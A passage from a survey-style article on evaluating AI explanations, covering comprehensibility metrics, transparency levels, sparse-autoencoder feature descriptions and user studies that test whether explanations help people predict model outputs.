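The second and third principles correspond to comprehensibility and faithfulness. The first is easy to overlook because most metrics presuppose that an explanation exists. The fourth has no real equivalent among the Co-12 properties. The nearest is confidence, but an explanation can state that the model is unsure without stopping the system from acting. A lender following NIST's principle would need a way to withhold the model's decision on an applicant unlike anyone in the model's data.

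ISO/IEC TS 6254, which the international standards bodies published in September 2025, defines explainability as a property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC acknowledge that the field's terminology is inconsistent, and use "explainability" as an umbrella term that also covers "interpretability". Like Sokol and Flach's later definition, theirs depends on the audience, so the same system could be explainable to its engineers but not to its users.

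The ISO/IEC specification is meant to help organisations choose methods and comply with regulations. It describes ten kinds of stakeholder, from developers and auditors to the people affected by a decision. Its taxonomy starts with what an audience needs, including the audience's expertise and the completeness and depth of the explanation, and then covers the form of the explanation and the technical constraints on the method. In the March 2025 draft, the concerns and limitations listed in an annex include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. Each of these can leave people satisfied with an explanation that misleads them.

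### Measuring comprehensibility

NIST's "meaningful" principle requires some way to tell whether people understand an explanation. The simplest approach is to measure the explanation's size. Nauta and colleagues found that some researchers counted the features in an attribution, the rules in a list, or the average number of steps through a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions). Others measured how much an explanation's parts repeat each other.

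These counts are quick to obtain, but they are only proxies. A short explanation can also be useless. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, notes that it is trivial to produce an easily understood explanation that has nothing to do with the prediction. Some evidence also suggests that longer can be better. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, cite several studies in which people found larger models more interpretable, but they also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that longer models are harder to predict.

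Researchers can give people an explanation and record how long they take to answer questions about it, how many they answer correctly, or how difficult they say it was. Lage and colleagues used all three measures to find out which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest to use. They studied decision sets, collections of independent if-then rules. Participants saw rules describing an alien's tastes in food or the medicines that suited its symptoms. The alien was imaginary so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

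Each participant had to work out what the rules recommended for a particular alien, check whether a suggested recommendation was right, and say whether changing one fact about the alien would alter the answer. The experiments varied the size of the rule set, the number of times the relevant facts appeared in it, and the number of new concepts. A new concept was a combination of facts, which the rules either named or wrote out in full each time.

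| What varied | Range | Approximate extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 to 10 | 1 second per rule |
| Items in each rule's conclusion | 2 to 5 | 2 seconds per item |
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | 6 seconds per concept |
| Appearances of the relevant facts | 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 seconds per appearance |

Over the whole range, new concepts added about 20 seconds to an answer, greater length about 10, and repetition a few seconds at most. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant for both food and medicine, the effect of length for only one of them, and the effect of repetition for neither. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets have worked hard to reduce overlap between rules, the kind of complexity that mattered least here.

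Naming a concept also slowed people down. In the technical report on the experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the combination out. For the lender, this would mean writing "high debt and low income" in a notice instead of defining "overstretched" and then using that word. Lage and colleagues had predicted that names would save time by replacing long clauses. They suggest that names may have made the rules harder to scan, and that the result might change if a concept were familiar or came up more often.

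None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy came first and speed second, so they probably coped with harder rules by taking longer. Measuring accuracy alone could have made complexity seem not to matter. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, also found much larger effects on time than on accuracy.

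People's ratings of difficulty mostly followed their response times, which suggests that researchers could save money by asking for ratings instead of measuring response times. But Lage and colleagues warn that the payment scheme may have produced this result. Participants received $3 however long they took, so slow questions lowered their hourly pay.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because more than half failed the practice questions. The remaining participants were more comfortable with logical rules than many loan applicants would be. The exact timings probably wouldn't apply to applicants reading a denial notice, but unfamiliar concepts seem likely to slow them down at least as much.

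### Choosing the level of detail

The length of an explanation depends on its granularity, the level of detail at which it is given. For an image, the units might be pixels, regions or whole objects. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels. Nobody can read a number for each one, so people see the numbers as a coloured heatmap and have to guess what the bright patches mean. The explanation "the wheel" is much easier to read, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the wheel's shape or its colour.

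In text, the units might be sentences, words or tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). Scoring each token is precise but makes the explanation tiring to read, while sentence scores are easy to read but can hide the important part. For example, a model's output for "The staff were friendly but I would not come back" may depend almost entirely on "not".

Concepts are larger units that people have words for, such as stripes or beaks. A model doesn't come with a list of its concepts, so a method has to find patterns inside the model and match them to human labels. These matches can be wrong. According to Nauta and colleagues, one common check is intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the pattern and the labelled object by the total area they cover. If a "beak" pattern marks 100 pixels, the real beak covers 100, and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or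 about 0.33. An explanation that mentions the beak would then be easy to read but only loosely connected to the model.

The choice of unit also affects how accurate an explanation appears. The best weighted sum for the loan formula used three separate facts. An analyst could instead treat two of the facts as one unit, which counts as 1 only when both are true. Fitting a new sum to the same eight applicants gives these results:

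| Units | Best weighted sum | Average squared error | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment; high debt; low income | 0.3*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.3*c* | 0.030 | 7 of 8 |
| Missed payment; high debt with low income | 0.43*a* + 0.69*bc* | 0.017 | 8 of 8 |
| Missed payment with high debt; low income | 0.46*ab* + 0.49*c* | 0.074 | 7 of 8 |

Combining debt with income makes the explanation shorter and nearly halves the error, because the model uses them together. Combining the missed payment with debt makes it equally short but more than doubles the error. Coarser units can therefore be more accurate, depending on what they combine. But even the best grouping is less accurate than the original sum for the applicant with all three problems. It predicts a score of 1.11, while the original sum matched the true score of 0.9.

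The results of tests that remove inputs depend on whether the inputs are removed individually or in groups. Suppose that removing either high debt or low income from a loan applicant's data lowers the model's score by 0.4. An attribution that gives each of them 0.4 is correct by this test. But removing both also lowers the score by 0.4, so a lender that added the two numbers together to describe the applicant's "finances" would report 0.8, twice the true effect. In images, adding individual effects can instead understate the combined effect. Removing one pixel may change nothing because its neighbours carry the same information, even if removing the whole region would change the answer.

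Comparing the size or accuracy of two explanations makes little sense unless they use the same units. A fair comparison would also include the reader's effort, since Lage and colleagues' results suggest that learning a new unit may take as much time as a shorter explanation saves.

### Can the criteria be added into one score?

A single score would help anyone choosing between explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues describe some proposals for calculating one. The usual first step is to put every metric on the same scale, for example by setting random explanations at 0 and perfect ones at 1. The second step is to combine the results with a weighted sum or a harmonic mean, a type of average that low values pull down sharply.

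Single scores also help with training, which adjusts a model to improve one number. Designers of decision sets already combine accuracy with penalties for the number, length and overlap of rules. Nauta and colleagues want training to account for more of the Co-12 properties, as most existing attempts cover only one or two. Experiments could supply some of the weights for these penalties. In Lage and colleagues' results, one new concept slowed readers about as much as six extra rules, so a new concept could carry six times the penalty of an extra rule.

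That calculation works because both kinds of complexity cost seconds. There is no such common unit for readability and correctness, and the ranking can depend entirely on the formula. Imagine three explanations with made-up scores:

| Explanation | Correctness | Ease of reading | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
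| Simple but irrelevant | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The detailed explanation has the highest ordinary average, while the moderate one has the highest harmonic mean. The irrelevant explanation ties with the moderate one on the ordinary average, even though the irrelevant explanation contains nothing true about the model.

Combining ratings into one score can also hide real changes. In *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024), a language model explained events in business processes using extra information, including which steps caused which. In the user study, this information improved the perceived fidelity of the explanations but made them seem less interpretable. If the two ratings had been combined, these changes could have cancelled out, and a company would have seen no reason to prefer either version.

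Using the score as a design target creates a further problem. Dembinsky and colleagues note that many methods for generating counterfactuals already aim for the fewest changes, so a good result on that measure is weak evidence that the explanations are any better. Stumpf and colleagues advise against adding up correct answers even within a single test of understanding. Because questions vary in difficulty, they recommend looking at each one separately.

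Nauta and colleagues prefer to show the properties side by side, on a radar chart or a label like those on consumer products. They accept that no method will do well on all twelve, since some properties conflict. A chart shows these conflicts, but someone still has to decide how to handle them.

A better compromise is probably to set minimum requirements before comparing explanations. NIST's four principles work this way, since a system is supposed to satisfy all of them. Stumpf and colleagues likewise want researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on users. Within one application, it may then be reasonable to weight the remaining criteria by its users' needs and combine them.

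## Can a person follow the model itself?

Most of the criteria above apply to explanations. If a model is simple enough, people may be able to follow it directly, and then nobody has to check whether a separate explanation is accurate. Lipton calls this transparency and distinguishes three levels of it:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. In the strictest sense, a person can hold the entire model in mind at once. In practice, this means taking the inputs and parameters and working through every calculation in a reasonable time.
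- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch in a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on new data. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

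People have none of these forms of transparency, as Lipton points out.

No type of model is inherently simulatable. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree, a long list of rules or a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He admits that a "reasonable time" for working through a model is subjective, but thinks human abilities are so limited that estimates could differ by only several orders of magnitude. Even three orders of magnitude is a wide range, equal to the difference between ten steps and ten thousand.

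Lipton also notes that a model's size and the work needed to make one prediction are separate limits on whether a person can follow it. A full decision tree with ten questions per case contains 1,023 questions, and one with twenty questions per case contains more than a million. An applicant could still check a single decision in the larger tree by answering twenty questions, but an auditor who wanted to know how all applicants are treated would have to read the whole tree.

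Decomposability has its own problem, which is that a parameter can seem to have an obvious meaning and still mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts flu. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes facts such as old age. The following made-up numbers show how this can happen:

| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
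|---|---|---|
| Older people | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Younger people | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Vaccinated people get less flu in both age groups, but more overall, because most of them are old. A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +0.03. Adding age to the model changes the weight to −0.075. Both weights are correct, but someone who reads them as the vaccine's effect will draw opposite conclusions from the two models.

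### Are the levels nested?

Later writers turned Lipton's levels into a ranking. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) claim that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Belle and Papantonis (2020) rank the levels in the same order in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*. In their scheme, a linear model drops from simulatable to decomposable when it has too many inputs and interactions.

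A model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, a tree might have three questions, such as "Is *x*17 above 0.4?", and use data whose owner has removed the names of the inputs. Anyone can work out the tree's answer, so it is simulatable. But people using it may not know what *x*17 represents, and Lipton says that anonymous inputs can rule out decomposability.

The lender's formula, max(0.1, 0.5*a*, 0.9*bc*), is a less obvious case. Anyone can compute it with three multiplications and two comparisons, and its inputs have clear meanings. But no single weight describes the effect of high debt (*b*). High debt adds nothing to an applicant's score without low income, but with low income it adds 0.8, or 0.4 if there is also a missed payment. The best weighted sum gives high debt a weight of 0.3, which is the average over these cases but not the effect for any actual applicant.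 The 0.9 makes sense only if "high debt with low income" counts as one part, so whether the formula is decomposable depends on how one divides it.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that a simulatable model is one that people can think about as a whole, which requires understanding its parts. Their claim would then be true by definition, but a person who got the right output by following the steps would not have shown that the model is simulatable. Most tests of simulatability check only the output.

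The claim about algorithmic transparency depends partly on a change in the term's meaning. Lipton uses it for the training procedure, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it mainly for the process that leads from an input to an output. Anyone who can simulate a model can follow that process, but may know nothing about how the model was trained. For example, a person can work through the loan formula without knowing how the lender arrived at it.

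It seems better to treat the levels as separate properties. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares 16 methods on 216 datasets. They assign each method one main property: simulatability for decision trees, decomposability for linear models, and algorithmic transparency for methods that classify a case by finding the most similar stored examples. Because they know of no generally accepted metric for interpretability, they used proxies such as the size of a tree or the number of inputs a linear model uses. A method that searches for the smallest accurate trees took up to 100 times as long to train as the ordinary tree method.

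### Counting operations

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) measures how much work a prediction takes by counting the operations a computer performs for one input. Each level of a decision tree adds three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the tree ends there, and choosing a direction. In the paper's example, reaching an answer five levels down takes 17 operations, and ten levels down takes 32. The same tree can therefore be easier to follow for some inputs than for others.

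To test whether these counts predict human performance, the researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed an addition question and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. For the last two, a worksheet listed each multiplication and addition. Participants then had to say what each model would output after a small change to one input, without space to redo the calculation. All answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both.

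| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did better than chance at calculating the network's output, but not at predicting how it would respond to a change. Carrying out a model's steps is evidently easier than understanding what they do. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network, and few loan officers would have that much time.

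People took longer with all three models when there were more operations. Slack and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy also fell, but their results show this clearly only for trees. They suggest that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations. However, only the networks had that many, so the difficulty could come from the type of model instead.

The inputs in this study were letters such as *a* and *b* from artificial data, so that nobody could use background knowledge. Most people could still follow the trees, which supports the counterexample to nesting.

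### Scoring formulas

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to measure decomposability as well. They generated 1,000 mathematical formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about them in an online survey. Each respondent answered four questions on each property and rated their confidence in every answer. The researchers advertised the survey at their institutions, on Twitter and on a Reddit forum for casual mathematics, and received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers.

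For simulatability questions, respondents had to find the closest output for a formula and its inputs, or identify the graph that matched the formula. Decomposability questions were about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range while the others stay fixed, for example whether the result is always defined. These questions capture part of what Lipton meant by decomposability, but the variables had names like *x*1, so the survey could not test whether the inputs meant anything to people.

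The researchers then multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a linear model to the results. It estimates a formula's interpretability, as a percentage, by starting at 79.1 and subtracting:

- 0.2 for each variable, constant or operation;
- a further 0.5 for each operation;
- a further 3.4 for each operation that isn't basic arithmetic, such as a cosine;
- a further 4.5 each time one of these is applied directly to another.

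Adding "+ 1" to a formula therefore lowers its score by 0.9 points, while putting a cosine around it lowers the score by at least 4.1, even though the cosine adds fewer symbols. The estimate is rough, since it explains only about half of the variation in 73 groups of similar formulas. Even so, when Virgolin and colleagues used it to search for formulas that fit 13 datasets, the results were as accurate as those from minimising length, or significantly more accurate, at the same level of trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

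Virgolin and colleagues combined the answers about both properties because they assumed the two were equally good proxies for interpretability. The score therefore can't distinguish a formula that is easy to calculate but hard to reason about from one with the opposite problem. They published their survey data, so other researchers could score the properties separately.

### Does seeing the formula help?

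Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a more sensitive measure of simulatability than right and wrong answers. In their first two experiments on apartment prices, people guessed what the model would predict, and the researchers measured how far each guess was from the actual prediction. They also recorded how far people's own price estimates were from the model's.

The two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The eight-input model kept these numbers and added weights for six more inputs. In the first two experiments, four groups saw one of these models, with or without its formula, and a fifth group saw no model. Each group in the first experiment had about 250 people, who saw ten practice apartments and then twelve test apartments.

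The formula helped people predict the two-input model, but those who saw the eight-input formula guessed worse than everyone else, including people who saw no formula. One of its weights may have confused them, because the model subtracted money for each extra room. It did so because the number of rooms overlaps with other measures of size, the same problem as in Lipton's flu example.

To test whether people could catch mistakes, the researchers put two odd apartments at the end. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two-input model priced it at $1.19 million, although it had sold for $649,000. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. Later experiments changed the set-up:

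| Experiment | People | Design | Did people who saw a formula correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (*p* = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the US | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before learning about the model | No clear difference (*p* = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Two-input model only; half the people saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning (*p* < 0.001); no clear difference with it (*p* = 0.996) |

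Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if seeing a formula had no effect. For the two-bathroom apartment, there was no clear difference in how far people with and without a formula departed from the model's price.

Information overload, which the warning seems to have countered, may not be the only reason people with a formula missed mistakes. In the first two experiments, people wrote down a guess of the model's prediction just before giving their own price. Those who could simulate the model well therefore wrote down a number that was too high, and may have stayed close to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step.

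People with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one, though they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions. But on the two-bathroom apartment, people without a model came closer to the true price.

Transparency may still help people find mistakes. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. Someone auditing a lender's model might benefit from its formula in the same way, even if a loan officer processing many applications would not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until someone asks for it, flagging unusual cases, and having people make their own estimate first. They tested only one prediction task, so the results might differ for other tasks or kinds of model.

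### Can neural networks be made decomposable?

Nobody can work through a language model with billions of parameters by hand, so researchers have looked for meaningful parts inside such models. Individual neurons are often poor candidates because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, using overlapping patterns of activity. A feature here is something the network represents internally, not one of its inputs.

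A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes the list of numbers **x** that one layer produces for a token and rebuilds it as a sum:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + *z*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a fixed pattern, which researchers treat as a feature, and each *z* is that feature's activity. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers and also penalises total activity, so only a few features are active at a time.

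The features come without names. A language model therefore reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "legal terminology". A second language model then tries to predict the feature's activity from the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes three versions of this test:

- In simulation, the second model estimates the feature's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity.
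- In detection, it reads a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

All three measure decomposability by treating each part as a small model to simulate. Researchers often report balanced accuracy for detection and fuzzing. This averages the success rates on active and inactive examples, so guessing scores 0.5.

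*Activation Oracles* (2025) tested 20,000 features from each of three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. About 15,000 per layer had descriptions that scored above 80% on detection.

But a high score may be weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's real parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed at, or close to, random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. The rest of each restricted autoencoder could still learn, and in one version the patterns themselves could turn by up to about 37 degrees. Even so, the ordinary autoencoders should have had a larger advantage if they had learned the network's own features. Chen cites a similar result by Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders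 scored almost as well on networks with random parameters as on trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Chen found a different problem in fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues internal features. Inactive examples averaged 3.6 marked tokens, while active ones averaged 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive examples, but not the description or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 features from the small language model GPT-2. The language models that had scored those features reached 0.838.

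The language models weren't necessarily relying on the marks. When Chen gave both kinds of example the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of the one original model that could be rerun barely changed. In a separate simulation test, Chen had a commercial model called Jev predict the activity of 49 features on ordinary web text. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another feature's description. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activity.

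Newer tests are more demanding. The description "sports" might pass an ordinary test for a football feature, because most random passages have nothing to do with sport. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes passages where the feature being tested is inactive but a similar one is active. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions, so that neither grades its own. For image models, the benchmark in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has a language model use an explanation to predict which of two pictures activates a feature more.

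*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that needs no list of features. One copy of a language model describes a pattern of activity in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. A description could pass this test by identifying the pattern without saying what the network uses it for. Testing whether a description predicts a feature's activity has the same limitation. Chen cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that a description can score well and still miss what a part of the network causes.

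Even with perfect descriptions of the features, a person could not simulate a large network. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders had 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small language model with 26 layers. Autoencoders of that size for every layer would produce about 1.9 million features. If 80 were active per layer, the lowest number tested, a person would have to consider about 2,080 features for each token and work out how the features in each layer affect those in the next.

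## Does an explanation help people predict what the model will do?

Nobody can work through a large model by hand, so most people have to rely on explanations of it. A simulation test measures whether those explanations help people predict what the model will do. Participants see the model's output in some cases and then predict it in others. If they predict better with explanations than without them, they have learned something about the model's behaviour from the explanations.

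Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and say how the input would have to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the counterfactual version easier to run. They edited the inputs and asked people to predict the new outputs.

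A counterfactual question can expose a misleading explanation. For example, a study might ask participants whether the lender would still have denied the applicant with all three problems if that applicant had not missed a payment. The correct answer is yes, and the rationale "high debt and low income" points to it. The weighted sum from earlier would lead people to expect a loan, even though it matched the applicant's original score exactly.

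Hase and Bansal's forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs, each with the true answer and the model's prediction.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In each round, participants saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true answer, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the edited version. The second round added explanations of the original predictions. In both tests, the measured effect was the change in participants' accuracy between the two rounds.

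### Four controls

Earlier simulation tests could make a useless explanation look helpful. Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls against this.

They kept the test items separate from the explained items. A LIME explanation can include the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees one for a test item can read off the answer. Three earlier studies tested people on the same items they had explained.

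They also measured how well participants predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations, because people learn from examples alone. Participants were already correct 63% of the time on text and 71% on tables, compared with 50% for guessing. Without this baseline, readers might have credited the explanations for that accuracy.

The third control balanced the model's right and wrong answers. One of the models was right about 81% of the time, so a person could predict its output that often by always giving the correct answer, without knowing anything about the model. When half the test items are mistakes, this strategy scores only 50%. Similarly, half of the edits in the counterfactual test changed the model's prediction. But the model is wrong far more often in the test than in normal use, so the scores don't show how well people would predict it in practice.

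Finally, participants had to answer every question. Suppose an explanation lets people predict 10 cases out of 100 correctly but doesn't help with the rest. They would score 100% if they could skip the other 90, but about 55% if they had to guess.

### Hase and Bansal's results

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses in supervised sessions. One task was to predict whether a neural network would classify an excerpt from a film review as positive or negative. The other was to predict whether a network would classify a person's income as above $50,000, based on a table of facts about the person.

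Each session tested one of five methods. LIME showed the weights of five features. Anchor gave a rule under which the prediction would very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary edited the input step by step until the prediction changed. Prototype, itself a model, classified each input by its most similar stored example and showed people that example. Composite combined the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The reviews and income columns combine both tests, and the other two columns group the same responses by test.

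| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the results in bold were statistically significant (LIME on income, *p* = .014, and Prototype in the counterfactual test, *p* = .032). The other results had margins of error of about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of several points.

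One failure involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The network classified it as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME's explanation listed all three words but gave them tiny weights, so it didn't suggest that changing them would matter. After seeing explanations from the various methods, people predicted correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

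Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had "thought what it did". Composite received some of the highest ratings, including 5.10 for income, where it raised accuracy by only 0.33 points. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people could tell which explanations were helping them, but they point out that this doesn't prove the ratings are useless.

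### How much can two significant results show?

If no explanation had any effect, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of producing *p* < .05. Twenty independent comparisons would produce one such result on average, and two or more 26% of the time. These comparisons aren't independent, because the table uses every response twice, but two significant results are not strong evidence of an effect.

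Hase and Bansal mention no correction for this. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the .05 threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .0025 for all twenty, .005 for the ten in one grouping and .01 for the five in a single column. Neither result meets even the .01 threshold. Hase and Bansal call both improvements "clear" in their conclusion, but they also advise caution because of the wide margins of error.

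The pattern may still be informative. All five methods have positive estimates in the counterfactual test, but three have negative estimates in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype's explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. This study can't confirm that hypothesis, but it is worth testing in a larger one.

Practice could also account for some of the gains. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) note in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that the order of the rounds was not randomized and everyone answered without explanations first. By the second round, people had already seen the test items, and in the forward test they had also studied the examples twice. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice mattered.

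### Letting people edit the input

Sixteen examples may be too few to learn how a model behaves. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 online participants experimented with a model that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so the participants had little prior knowledge to rely on.

For each review, participants guessed the model's output and then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in its answer, without changing the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. The model's output updated as they typed, and each person saw its predictions for about 225 different texts on average. During training, most groups also saw explanations after guessing. Participants did a test review without explanations after every two training reviews, so they didn't have to remember what they had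 learned for long.

Some participants worked with a linear model that gave each word a weight, and others with BERT, a neural network for text. The explanations for BERT included LIME and integrated gradients, which adds up how the output responds as the input changes from a blank reference to the real text. Two other groups saw word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of them also saw the 40 words with the largest weights.

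| Model and explanation | Correct predictions | Test reviews flipped | Drop in confidence in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, imitator's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, imitator's weights and top words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

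No explanation significantly improved people's predictions, even for the linear model, whose weights describe exactly how it works. To predict its output, a person would have to remember the weights of many words and add them up. Editing a text to flip the output is easier, because knowing a few influential words is enough. People who had seen the imitator's top words flipped more than twice as many of BERT's outputs as people who had seen no explanation, but they were no better at predicting what BERT would output.

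The prediction scores probably understate what people learned, since they combine all the guesses from training and testing, including those participants made before seeing any explanation. The evidence on editing the linear model is weaker than Arora and colleagues report. They describe the extra drop in confidence as significant at *p* < .05, but in their table it is significant only at *p* < .1, with a margin of error that includes zero.

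### Human studies from 2026

More recent experiments have found larger effects, especially when people can see the explanation while they answer. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested how well 340 people could predict a neural network's classifications of wines or mushrooms. Participants were shown the weights of a linear model, a small decision tree, or both as an explanation of the network. Each person answered some questions with the explanation on screen and some without it.

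People who had learned the tree were right more often when they could see it than when they couldn't, by 79% to 64% for mushrooms and 75% to 64% for wine. For people who had learned the weights, seeing them made no significant difference. Which format was better also depended on the data. With explanations visible, the tree beat the weights on mushrooms (79% against 66%), but people who had learned the weights did better on wine from memory (72% against 64%). Every group saw explanations at some point, so the study can't show how much either format helps compared with examples alone.

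*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did include such a group. It compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation, one giving a single changed value and the other a range of values. For example, a loan applicant might learn that a debt of $4,000 would have been acceptable, or that any debt up to $6,000 would have been. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model.

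Baer and colleagues tested how accurate an explanation has to be. In their line-chart experiment, the simulated AI's answer depended on whether one part of the line contained a peak or a dip, and the explanations highlighted between 55% and 100% of that part. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

| Correctness of highlights | Average accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
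| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants would have scored 50% by guessing, so the highlights barely helped once 30% of them were in the wrong place. Yet 40% of the participants who saw these flawed highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect ones.

### Can people succeed without learning about the model?

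People find it easier to predict a model that behaves as they would. González and colleagues showed how this can change which explanation method seems best. Their participants read a question and a passage, then selected the answer they thought a model would give. One model did the task normally. The researchers had trained the other to follow a silly rule, picking the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Two explanation methods each highlighted the ten most influential words, which participants could see as they answered.

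| Model | No explanation | Simple gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Silly rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

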